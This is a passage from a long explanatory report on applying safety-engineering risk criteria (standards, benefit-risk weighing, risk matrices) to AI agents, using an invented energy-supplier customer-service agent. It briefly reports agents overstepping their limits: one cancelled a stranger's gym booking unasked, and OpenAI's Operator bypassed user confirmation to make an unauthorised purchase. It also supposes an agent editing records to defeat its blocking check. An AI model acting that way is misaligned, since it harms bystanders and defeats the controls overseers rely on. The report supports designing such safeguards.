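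A defender of grading can reply that rigorous development doesn't guarantee the behaviour of ordinary software either. Khlaaf accepts this, at least for the most complex systems. But aviation has decades of experience with software built under its levels, and nobody has a comparable record for language models. Khlaaf still wants rigorous engineering for the software around a model, where an ordinary coding error can have serious effects. In one case, a calculation that produced an invalid number caused uncontrolled acceleration.

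Khlaaf would deal with the model itself by extending the techniques to "data lineage", a record of where the training data came from and what happened to it. Developers could then grade the evidence about data, testing and monitoring according to the worst effect of a failure. That seems reasonable, but the energy supplier rents its model and probably cannot see the training data. The objection therefore means that developers can't apply the existing lists of techniques to the model and expect the usual confidence, but they could still use grading if somebody finds techniques that work.

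### What standards bodies have done

Standards bodies have been looking for such techniques for several years. TR 5469 gives an example scheme that sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently. A language model that takes free text from the public seems to belong in Class III, although the report does not classify such systems.

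The scheme also classifies systems by how they use AI. At levels A and B, the AI is part of a safety function or helps engineers develop one. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect on the function. Class III technology has an accepted route only at level D.

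The energy supplier's agent could be level C or level D, depending on what the company assumes about it. If the company relies on the agent attempting a dangerous cancellation only once every two years, the agent affects how often the blocking program has to act, which suggests level C. If the company assumes that the agent is always attempting one, the agent's error rate no longer matters to the calculation, and level D is easier to justify.

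The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is the successor to TR 5469. DIN's project notice for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, describes requirements for developers to use alongside existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers all types of AI unless it states otherwise and gives specific details on machine learning. A third part will contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

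Carmakers have had their own specification since December 2024, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. In October 2026, ISO registered a project for one part of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. This part will set general requirements for any AI technology in safety-related vehicle systems, and later parts will cover particular methods such as machine learning.

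In aviation, the American body SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019. It began with a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains why manufacturers cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. The committee is now writing a standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in late October 2026 the standard was still a draft, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a new target of 31 December.

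EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and that EASA will extend the rules to generative AI later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

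The regulator's work is least complete on advanced automation, which is closest to what companies want from agents. The energy supplier could borrow ideas from all of these documents, but none is a finished procedure for approving a customer-service agent built on a language model.

### Putting the rigour around the agent

Until such a procedure exists, engineers can give the agent no safety credit, meaning they don't count on its good behaviour to reduce the risk. They assume that it may take any action its tools allow, and rely on simple components around it to prevent the dangerous ones. Only those components then need high integrity, which conventional techniques can provide.

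The idea is older than language models. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified high-performance controller does the normal work, and a simpler, verified controller can override it when it is about to do something unsafe. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) recommends this pattern for agents. TR 5469 describes a similar design, sometimes called a "safety cage", in which a conventional program sets the range within which the AI may act.

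A simple check can prevent harm whatever an agent's reasons for acting. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case, reported by ABC News, in which an Australian man asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check whether it was allowed to cancel other people's reservations, and it removed the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man up to third. He had not asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation. A few lines of code to check who owned a reservation would have prevented the removal.

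That check belonged in the gym's software, which neither the user nor the agent's developer controlled. A company that gives an agent access to other organisations' systems cannot assume that those systems have such checks, so it should also limit what the agent can send to them.

The check must also be outside the agent's control. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed user confirmation and made an unauthorised purchase. If the energy supplier's agent can edit customer records, it can take somebody off the list of dependent customers, and the blocking program will let the cancellation through. The agent therefore needs separate credentials that don't allow it to change the list or the program.

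Lu and Bengio propose a broader set of protections. The software around the agent would control its information, tools and permissions. Before any consequential action, conventional checks and supervisory AI models would assess whether the agent is authorized to take it and what effects it might have. The software could then allow the action, request a new plan, pass the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. The conventional checks could earn a safety integrity level in the usual way, but the supervisory models could not, because they are also learned models and may share the agent's faults.

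Simple checks block only the actions that their designers thought of. The energy supplier's program stops cancellations, but the agent could move a visit from tomorrow to three weeks from now and leave the customer just as cold. If one in five cut-offs happened this way, a perfect cancellation rule would still leave 0.1 cut-offs a year, 50 times the target. The company could add a rule against postponing visits, and another for each new route it discovers. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. Strict rules are practical for the energy supplier because dependent customers are only 1% of the total. A company whose agent schedules nurses' visits to seriously ill patients would have to restrict almost everything the agent does.

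No simple rule can catch bad advice. The agent might tell a customer with an oxygen machine that a flickering power supply can wait until Monday. It has not called a tool, so the blocking program has nothing to inspect. A program could search for certain words, but the same sentence might be sensible advice for another customer. The agent might also miss a customer's passing mention of the oxygen machine and fail to act on it, in which case there is no action to block.

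Subtle misjudgements are just as hard to catch. Suppose a customer says she is already skipping meals to pay her bills, and the agent puts her on a payment plan that is within the company's limits but more than she can afford. Each step follows the rules, but a careful clerk would have chosen differently. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the harm from agents comes from such misjudgements. The share could be large for a customer-service agent, which spends most of its time talking. The company can have clerks compare the agent's advice with their own in a sample of conversations, but it would then be relying on an estimated error rate again, with all the uncertainty that graded rigour was meant to avoid.

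## The case for weighing benefit against residual risk

Even if the energy supplier blocked every dangerous action it could think of, its agent would still sometimes give bad advice. The company would have to decide whether the agent's benefits justify the remaining risk. Makers of medical devices face this decision routinely, since a scalpel has to be sharp and an X-ray machine has to emit radiation. Under their risk standard, ISO 14971, they can sell a risky device if its medical benefit outweighs the risk.

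### How ISO 14971 works

The current edition is ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025. A manufacturer starts by writing down the device's intended use, including the condition it treats, the patients, the users and the setting. It also records "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is anything people will predictably do with the device that its maker did not intend. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), which adopts ISO's guidance on the standard unchanged, gives the example of some users knowingly reusing a disposable device despite a clear warning. The manufacturer has to analyse the risks of that reuse. The energy supplier's agent is meant to handle refunds, payment plans and engineer visits, but some customers will predictably ask it how long an oxygen machine can run on its battery.

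The manufacturer next lists the hazardous situations, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. For the agent, one such situation is a dependent customer without heat or power. The manufacturer then estimates each risk and compares it with criteria set beforehand, so that the results cannot influence the criteria. ISO does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer adds controls in the usual order, starting with safe design, then protective measures, then information for users. It may weigh the benefits against the risk only when the risk still exceeds the criterion and reducing it further is not practicable. If the evidence doesn't show that the benefits outweigh the risk, the risk remains unacceptable unless the manufacturer changes the device or its intended use.

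A device can be too dangerous as a whole even if each of its risks is acceptable on its own, so ISO also requires manufacturers to weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits. They can't calculate the overall risk by adding up the individual risks, because the harms differ in kind and some probabilities are little more than guesses. Risk controls can also conflict. In one of the guidance's examples, hospital staff must never leave an unconscious patient unattended, but must stand behind a screen while they take an X-ray.

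### Two probabilities

ISO splits the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm:

P = P1 × P2

The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a live wire under a device's cover. For a person to be exposed to the wire, the insulation has to crack (a 1 in 100 chance) and fall off (1 in 10), and the user has to switch the device on (1 in 10) and remove the cover (1 in 10). The probability of exposure, P1, is therefore 1 in 100,000. A person exposed to the wire has a 1 in 10 chance of discomfort, a 1 in 100 chance of a burn and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so the overall probability of a death is 1 in 100 million.

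For the invented agent, P1 is 0.5 cut-offs a year and P2 is 0.01 deaths per cut-off, which gives 0.005 deaths a year. Each kind of harm needs its own P2. If one cut-off in five put the customer in hospital (another invented figure), the company should expect one hospital stay every ten years as well as one death every 200 years.

Splitting the probability into P1 and P2 is practical for the energy supplier because different people control the two numbers. Programmers can lower P1 by restricting what the agent can do. The people who respond to a cut-off can lower P2, for instance by sending an engineer within four hours, which would protect customers whatever caused the cut-off. Some practitioners dislike the split. O'Leary calls it "pedagogical and not practical" in Bills and O'Leary's *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), an exchange on a professional forum. ISO makes the split optional.

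### When nobody can estimate the probability

The company may not know the agent's error rate, and without it the company can't estimate P1. The guidance lists software failure among the cases where probabilities are difficult to estimate. When manufacturers can't estimate the probability of harm, they should judge the risk by its severity alone and concentrate on preventing the hazardous situation or stopping it from causing harm. BSI's *Medical device software*, a publication of international guidance on software risks, gives severity alone as the usual basis for judging them.

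If a manufacturer can estimate only one of P1 and P2, the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests setting the other to 1. This is most useful when the known probability is extremely low. Suppose a wrong answer about tariffs has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a death. Even if the agent gave a wrong answer in all of its million conversations a year, the company would expect only one death in 1,000 years, and it wouldn't need to know the error rate.

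The same assumption gives an alarming result for cut-offs. Dependent customers have about 10,000 conversations a year with the agent. The table shows what happens if the agent tries to cancel a visit in every one, and each cancellation that gets through leaves the customer without heat or power.

| Invented figures, per year | Cut-offs | Deaths if P2 is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimated error rate | 0.5 | 0.005 |
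| Error in every conversation with a dependent customer | 10,000 | 100 |
| The same, with a blocking program that misses 0.4% | 40 | 0.4 |
| The same, but the agent has no power to cancel visits | 0 | 0 |

With 100 deaths a year, each dependent customer's risk would be 1 in 40, which is 250 times HSE's limit for the public. Nobody believes the agent is this bad, but the assumption shows how much would depend on the other safeguards. A blocking program that misses 0.4% of dangerous cancellations seemed good enough when the agent attempted one every two years, but it would let through 40 out of 10,000. The company would do better to take away the agent's power to cancel visits.

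The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, set the probability of a dangerous malfunction at 100%. An amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), revised how manufacturers classify software, but the current text still reads "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1". As the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, points out, this applies only when a manufacturer chooses the software's safety class. Manufacturers can use a realistic probability when they estimate risk. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that a second edition might not appear until 2029.

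Software belongs in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if controls outside the software make the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it belongs in class B if the software could cause only non-serious injury, and in class C if it could cause serious injury or death. According to the Johner Institute, controls outside the software include a motor that physically cannot turn too fast, an independent system on its own hardware, and a user who checks a value before anyone acts on it. A monitor inside the same software can reduce the risk but not the class, so adding a second language model as a monitor within the agent's own software would not change its class. The energy supplier's agent would probably be in class C even if it couldn't cancel visits, because its advice could still kill someone.

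The Johner Institute objects to risk estimates that assume software is certain to fail, because hardly any standalone software would then be acceptable. It suggests that manufacturers can assume new software fails at most once in 100 uses, if they develop it professionally and their tests run nearly all of the relevant code. An agent's developer could not rely on this figure, because running all of the code reveals little about how a language model behaves. The energy supplier would have to estimate the failure rate from actual conversations.

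### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

A company that followed only ISO 14971 could stop reducing a risk early. If the energy supplier set its limit at 0.01 deaths a year, the agent's estimated 0.005 would be within it, and the standard would not require further controls for that risk.

European law is stricter. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino reported that this requirement left certification bodies unsure how much reduction was enough. The regulation does set one limit, which is that manufacturers need not reduce a risk in ways that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. ISO lists this approach, alongside ALARP, among the policies a manufacturer can adopt.

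In Europe, the benefit can therefore justify a risk that remains high, as in ISO's procedure, and it also determines when the manufacturer may stop adding controls. Under ALARP, the energy supplier could refuse the human check that costs £60,000 a year by choosing a disproportion factor of 2. Under the European rule for devices, it could not refuse the check because of the cost, but it could argue that checking every action would delay urgent visits and leave people in cold homes for longer. It might then have a person check cancellations, where a delay does little harm, and let the agent book visits unchecked.

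### Guidance for machine learning

AAMI, an American medical instrumentation association, and BSI have written guidance, numbered 34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The American version appeared in March 2023, according to Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023). The software company Enzyme reports that this version strongly influenced a specification ISO published in June 2026.

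The final draft of that specification, SIST's *Medical devices* (2026), repeats three differences that AAMI and BSI had identified between AI devices and other devices. AI devices learn from data, some can choose and carry out a treatment with little or no action by the user, and even well-trained clinicians may not understand how a device reached its result. The draft also advises manufacturers to set performance criteria before they test a model. BSI's *Medical devices*, the British edition, covers further risks such as biased training data and "drift", a change in a model's performance over time.

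Much of this applies to agents, particularly the concern about devices that act without a user. But the published version, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Manufacturers of those devices can still follow ISO 14971, which covers medical software in general, but they have to work out the hazards of language models without this supplement.

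### Why benefits should count

Of the five criteria, only ISO 14971 lets a company openly argue that a large benefit justifies a high risk. The benefit can be better health or quality of life, as well as less harm. A fixed numerical limit rules out any system that exceeds it, whatever its benefits, and HSE allows activities in its top band only for exceptional reasons. BMW's framework for automated driving took its structure from the approval of medicines, but it compares only collisions.

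Cochlear implants are one of the guidance's examples. Some of their parts have to last for decades inside the body, and manufacturers can't realistically test them for that long before selling them. They therefore weigh an uncertain risk of failure against the prospect of better hearing. The risk is sometimes too high, but a rule that demanded proof of reliability would keep every such implant off the market.

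Some agents may deserve the same treatment. An agent might let a paralysed man run his own household by voice, ordering his medicines, paying his bills and adjusting the heating. Its mistakes could hurt him, and it might make more of them than the carer who used to do these things. But it gives him more independence than a carer can, he bears the risk himself, and he can stop using it whenever he likes. A regulator who counted only the harm would deny him the choice to use it.

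ISO also requires manufacturers to collect information after release from users, installers, suppliers and public sources, and to review whether new hazards have appeared and whether the overall risk is still acceptable in relation to the benefits. They must also watch for changes in the state of the art, because a risk may no longer be worth taking once a safer alternative exists. This suits agents well because their underlying models change often. The energy supplier should reassess its agent when its model vendor releases an update, and when a competing vendor releases a model that misreads half as many requests.

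Because cut-offs are rare, the company would learn more from near misses, such as cancellations that the blocking program stopped or a clerk reversed in time.

### Warmer homes or a lower wage bill

In medicine, the patient who bears the risk usually gets the benefit, but a company may deploy an AI agent mainly to save on wages. For medical devices, ISO defines a benefit as a good effect on someone's health, patient management or public health, and does not let manufacturers weigh residual risks against economic or business advantages.

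Without that restriction, the energy supplier could justify almost any risk. Suppose the agent saves an invented £3 per conversation in wages, or £3 million a year. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, that saving would offset 1.5 expected deaths a year, which is 300 times the number the agent is expected to cause.

The company would instead have to show a benefit to its customers, preferably to the dependent customers who bear the risk. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 200 of them report a breakdown each year, and the agent gets an engineer to them half an hour sooner than the staff did because nobody has to wait on the phone. They gain 100 hours of heating a year. If a wrongful cut-off lasts 24 hours, they lose 12 hours a year to the agent's 0.5 cut-offs. The hours gained are about eight times the hours lost, but counting hours understates the harm, because one person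 without heat for a day and a night is in more danger than 48 people who each wait an extra half hour.

The guidance recommends asking whether a less risky alternative would bring the same benefit. Customers get an engineer sooner because the agent can book visits, and its power to cancel them doesn't help. If the company removed the cancellation tool, customers would keep all 100 hours and avoid most of the 12. Weighing each of an agent's powers separately is probably the most useful habit companies could adopt from medicine.

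The benefit also needs evidence. When a device has significant risks and its benefit is uncertain, the Bureau of Indian Standards calls for a simulation study or a clinical investigation. The energy supplier could run a trial that randomly assigns callers to the agent or to staff and compares how long they wait for an engineer. If waiting times have a standard deviation of three hours, the trial would need about 565 breakdowns in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-hour reduction at the 5% significance level. With 200 breakdowns a year among dependent customers, that would take more than five years. The company could finish much sooner by including its other customers, if it handles their calls in the same way. But it has little reason to run any trial unless a regulator asks for one.

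Experts have to make the final judgement, and the guidance recommends including people with clinical experience and some independence from the designers. An energy supplier has no obvious equivalent of the clinician, who knows what the patients need and did not build the device. It could ask a doctor or a patients' organisation to review the analysis, though someone would still have to give the reviewer the power to say no.

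Manufacturers must also tell users about significant residual risks, so that users can make an informed decision about using the device. A customer who learns that the agent occasionally cancels visits by mistake can act on that information only if the company still lets her speak to a clerk.

### Agents without a single intended use

Unlike the energy supplier, the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot name one task or one group of users that the agent is for. Somebody might use the agent in one afternoon to plan a holiday, move savings between accounts and check whether two medicines are safe together. If the developer added up the benefits and risks of all these uses, the benefit of millions of well-planned holidays could outweigh the harm of a few poisonings. The developer would have to weigh each use separately, but there is no complete list of uses.

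ISO's definition of a manufacturer partly solves this problem. Anyone who independently changes a device's intended use and offers it under their own name counts as the manufacturer of the modified device. By the same reasoning, an energy supplier that turns a general-purpose model into a customer-service agent would be responsible for the whole analysis, and the agent's use is narrow enough to analyse.

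This doesn't help when people get a general-purpose agent directly from its developer, because no company in between has narrowed its use. The developer could still apply the concept of foreseeable misuse and analyse what people predictably do with the agent, whatever the terms of service allow. The list of uses would be far longer than for a typical medical device, but the developer could start with those in which a mistake might kill someone.

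## Can severity and likelihood be scored by judgement?

A company that lists everything people might do with an agent can end up with hundreds of hazards, too many to study one by one. Many organisations sort such lists with a risk matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Someone who knows the system picks a likelihood and a severity for each hazard, which together place it in a cell. Green means the company accepts the hazard, yellow usually means it should monitor the hazard and reduce it if possible, and red means it must act.

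The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by several government agencies, advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Whoever rates a task as low-risk therefore helps decide whether an agent may do it.

### How a grid works

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is a typical current example, although it covers AI in general and not only agents. Assessors score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. These are its bands for likelihood and for financial loss:

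| Score | Likelihood | Chance | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | Unlikely | 5% to 20% | £10,000 to £50,000 |
| 3 | Possible | 20% to 50% | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| 4 | Likely | 50% to 80% | £200,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | Almost certain | Over 80% | Over £1 million |

The invented agent's errors are almost certain to happen and cost £30,000 a year, so they score 5 × 2 = 10. Cut-offs of dependent customers are harder to score. The toolkit has no impact band for injury or death and leaves such cases to stakeholders and experts, who would presumably choose 5. It also doesn't specify the period over which to assess likelihood. At 0.5 cut-offs a year, the chance of at least one is about 4% in a month, 39% in a year and 92% in five years. The same hazard scores 5, 15 or 25, depending on which period the assessor assumes.

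The formula for combining severity and likelihood is also a choice. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid with five levels of likelihood and four of severity. Each cell's score is 0.4 times the likelihood level plus 0.6 times the severity level, and Wall found no explanation for these weights. A catastrophe that almost never happens scores 2.8, more than the 2.6 for a negligible event that is almost certain. If the Army had multiplied the levels, as most users of grids do, the catastrophe would have scored 4 and the negligible event 5.

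### A smaller risk with a higher score

Multiplying levels can put risks in the wrong order even when every assessor agrees on the facts. Suppose that likelihood 3 means 1 to 10 times a year and likelihood 4 means 10 to 100 times. Severity 2 means a loss of £1,000 to £10,000, and severity 3 means £10,000 to £100,000. Here are two invented errors, unrelated to the energy supplier:

| | Times a year | Cost each time | Score | Expected loss a year |
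|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer error | 1.1 | £11,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | £12,100 |
| Frequent error | 95 | £9,500 | 4 × 2 = 8 | £902,500 |

A company that handled errors in order of score would start with the rarer one, even though the more frequent one costs about 75 times as much.

Both cells cover the same range of expected losses, from £10,000 to £1 million a year, so nothing justifies giving one a 9 and the other an 8. Each step up either scale multiplies the real quantity by about ten, so the company should add the levels, which gives both errors a 6. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), carmakers already do this under their safety standard, ISO 26262. Adding turns the reversed ranking into a tie, which is still a poor description of a 75-fold difference. The ranges for neighbouring totals also overlap, because cells with a total of 7 start at £100,000.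 The company can be sure that a higher total means a larger expected loss only if the totals differ by at least 2.

The UK toolkit can produce similar reversals. A 21% chance of losing £51,000 scores 9, while a 19% chance of losing £950,000 scores 8, even though the second expected loss is about 17 times as large.

### Cox's conditions

A company could avoid arithmetic altogether and rely on the colours. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined whether colours can agree with a quantitative measure of risk, likelihood multiplied by severity. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the proof. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the grid has to meet three conditions:

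- Every hazard in a red cell is riskier than every hazard in a green cell.
- If likelihood and severity rise gradually together, the colour never jumps from green straight to red.
- Hazards with equal risk get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, so Cox insists on it only for red and green.

Hazards with equal risk lie along a downward-sloping curve on the grid, since a more severe hazard carries the same risk only if it is less likely. Cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so these curves cut across cells. If a red cell and a green cell share an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge enters both cells. Hazards just above the curve in the green cell are then riskier than hazards just below it in the red cell, which breaks the first condition.

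Red cells cannot be in the lowest row or column either. Those cells reach down to zero on one of the scales, so they include hazards with almost no risk, lower than that of some hazards in the green corner.

Together, the three conditions require every cell in the lowest row and column to be green, and rule out red in the next row and column. With three colours, this leaves only one valid colouring for a 3×3 grid (five green cells, three yellow and one red) and one for a 4×4 grid (seven green, five yellow and four red).

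Few people colour their grids this way. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports on a review in which most of the papers examined had coloured their grids inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) rates weaknesses in the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, using a 3×3 grid with three low cells, three medium and three high. A weakness with low likelihood and medium impact is a low risk, but if both rise by one level, it becomes a high risk, skipping medium.

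A safety engineer might also object to Cox's colouring. In a 4×4 grid with equal bands, a catastrophe with a 20% chance of happening would be coloured green. Cox measures risk by expected loss, and a company can have good reasons to be stricter about rare disasters. Wall argues that colours should express how strongly the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. If so, the company should choose its own colours rather than copy them from a template.

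Even a well-coloured grid ranks hazards only coarsely. Cox found that typical grids can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

### Worse than a coin toss

Severe errors are often rarer than mild ones, as with the example agent's cut-offs and mistaken refunds. Grids perform worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated like this.

Cox showed this with a 2×2 grid in which hazards are low if both scores are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. If the boundaries are at 0.5 and each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every low hazard is at least as risky as every medium one. For example, a hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 is medium, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.065. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales is low, but its risk is about 0.14. A company that dealt with medium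 hazards before low ones would almost always put the less risky hazard first, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for the same failure in data on 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The grid still put the real infections in the right categories, although the riskiest infection rated "low" was 1,000 times as risky as the least risky infection with that rating. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added made-up infections that fitted the overall trend. They concluded that grids should inform decisions but not drive them.

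This is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from one dataset in which the researchers assigned the severities themselves. None of the infections reached the top two categories either, because blood services had already reduced the worst risks.

### What "unlikely" means

Assessors who choose a level by its name may mean different things by it. Wall cites research showing that people attach very different meanings to words for probability. Published scales also differ. A 15% chance is "unlikely" in the UK toolkit, but a frequency of 0.15 is "very high" on the scale that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted from Britain's National Health Service. One scale measures the chance of an event and the other measures how common an infection is, but a doctor and a civil servant reviewing the same agent could easily each apply the scale they know.

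Krisper gives an example from ISO 26262. One level of exposure covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets once a month or more. It is unclear which level applies to something that happens six times a year. Choosing the lower exposure level can reduce the required safety level by one grade, which Krisper estimates halves the development effort, so manufacturers have a strong reason to choose it.

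Using numbers doesn't fully solve the problem because, according to Wall, people treat probabilities below about 5% as zero. The example agent cuts off a dependent customer in 0.00005% of conversations, which sounds like never. The same rate expressed as "one customer every two years" is much harder to dismiss.

### Agent scores without units

Some recent schemes give each agent, or each of its actions, a single score. In Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, a language model or a person rates an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as consent, privacy and reversibility. The score is a weighted average:

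score = 100 × Σ(weight × rating) ÷ Σ(weights)

In the sample bands, software automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and passes anything higher to a person. In the worked example, filling in a sign-up form on an untrusted website scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the user's email address and identity first.

Satta Chiris and Mishra accurately call what they combine "perceived risk". Like the score Karim and colleagues gave a simulated warehouse robot, the score of 58 has no unit, so a company can use it to choose which actions a person should review, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

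An average can also hide a serious danger. Suppose that cancelling a dependent customer's visit is rated 1 for physical safety and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all weighted equally. The overall score is 28, so a company that used only the sample bands would approve the cancellation automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra also provide a separate measure of how unevenly the ratings are spread, which would be 72 out of 100 here, and they recommend reviewing such outliers.

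Other schemes have their own quirks:

- One of the AI developers whose safety frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, a certain catastrophe that is easy to detect scores 16, the same as a very unlikely catastrophe that is hard to detect. Detection helps only if somebody can still prevent the harm.
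- *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the top impact score to agents that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. It then scores autonomy separately, so the lack of human approval counts twice. It does require the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the impact score, which makes someone senior accountable for it.
- *MATRA* (2026) rates attacks on agents. If an attack needs several steps to succeed, its likelihood is that of the least likely step. Three independent steps with a 50% chance each would all succeed only 12.5% of the time, so this method errs on the side of caution.

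A safety case can turn such a score into a decision. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, illustrate statistical reasoning with an invented system that has a risk score of 0.18. The organisation's threshold is 0.25, so it considers the system acceptable. The example does not define the event, the period or the population. If the score were a probability, the energy supplier's agent could pass or fail the same threshold:

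| Possible meaning, with the example agent's figures | Value | Below 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one wrong action in a day | 0.24 | Yes |
| Chance of at least one wrong action in a week | 0.85 | No |
| Chance of cutting off any dependent customer in three months | 0.12 | Yes |
| Chance of cutting off any dependent customer in a year | 0.39 | No |
| Chance of cutting off one particular dependent customer in a year | 0.0001 | Yes |

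Lee and colleagues found this weakness in the field when they reviewed 112 studies, which often underspecified their criteria for acceptability. Their own case study, of an AI system that replaces one of two reviewers of government tenders, is much clearer about what happened and how often. The reviewers' decisions were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases with the AI and 3.0% without it, both below the limit of 5%. However, the difference is less than half a tender in the 200 synthetic ones they used, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

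### Why people keep using grids

A group can fill in a grid in an afternoon. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. At the energy supplier, for example, a programmer might rate wrongful cancellations as mild because customers can rebook, then learn from a clerk that some customers can't use the phone without power.

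Grids can also include harms that have no data or agreed price, such as breaches of privacy. Krisper wants to replace grids with fully quantitative methods, but inventing a price for a privacy breach would be no more objective than rating it red on a grid.

Lack of data is a weaker excuse for scoring by judgement when the harm can be counted. Wall points out that the experts who fill in a grid could help build a model instead. In his example, geologists estimate how often earthquakes happen and how strong they are, engineers estimate the damage, and a simulation combines these into a range of possible costs over 20 years. Many inputs to a model of an AI agent's risks would still be guesses, but a reviewer could challenge each one separately.

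A simple rule may work better than a grid for harms that nobody can count. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* calls for human confirmation before an agent sends, spends or changes anything, unless the impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is trivially reversible. Somebody still has to judge the impact, but a tester can try to undo an action to check whether it is reversible.

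### Repairs that work

Numerical bands are the easiest improvement, provided they specify the event, the period and the people at risk. They reduce misunderstandings, but the UK toolkit's reversal shows that they don't guarantee the right order.

Estimating losses directly gives more information than scoring them. Each estimate should be a range, to show the uncertainty. Suppose the energy supplier's experts are 90% confident that the agent will take between 50 and 200 wrong actions a year, and 90% confident that these will cost between £150 and £600 each on average. Multiplying the two lowest figures and the two highest gives a range of £7,500 to £120,000. This is too wide, because the number of wrong actions and their average cost are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If the two vary independently and follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the 90% range for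 the yearly loss is about £11,000 to £80,000. The chance of losing more than £50,000 is about 20%, and the chance of losing more than £100,000 is about 2%.

Krisper recommends plotting the chance of exceeding each size of loss, as a "loss exceedance curve", and comparing the curve with what the company is willing to lose. A manager can then set a meaningful limit, such as no more than a 5% chance of losing over £100,000 in a year. Deaths need a separate estimate, with a much wider range.

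Cox found little rigorous research on whether grids lead to better decisions. A fair comparison of grids and ranges would have two teams assess the same hazards before deployment, each using one method and neither seeing the other's work. A year or two later, researchers would take pairs of hazards and check how often each method had given the higher rating to the hazard that caused more harm. They would need about 200 independent pairs to distinguish a method that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss.

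The researchers would also have to record which safeguards each company added. If the energy supplier rates cancellations as red and then blocks them, there will be few cut-offs, and the rating will look like a false alarm. Counting the attempts that the blocking program stops would correct for this. For harms as rare as cut-offs, many companies would have to pool their records.

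## Can an agent's conditions of use be bounded?

Companies can combine their records of rare harms only if their agents work under similar conditions. An agent that makes one mistake in 10,000 conversations in May may make mistakes more often in January, when boilers break down and customers are cold and worried. The May rate holds only for the kinds of request customers made in May. Before a company uses a failure rate to accept a risk, it has to state the conditions behind the rate and keep the agent within them.

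### How automated driving sets the limits

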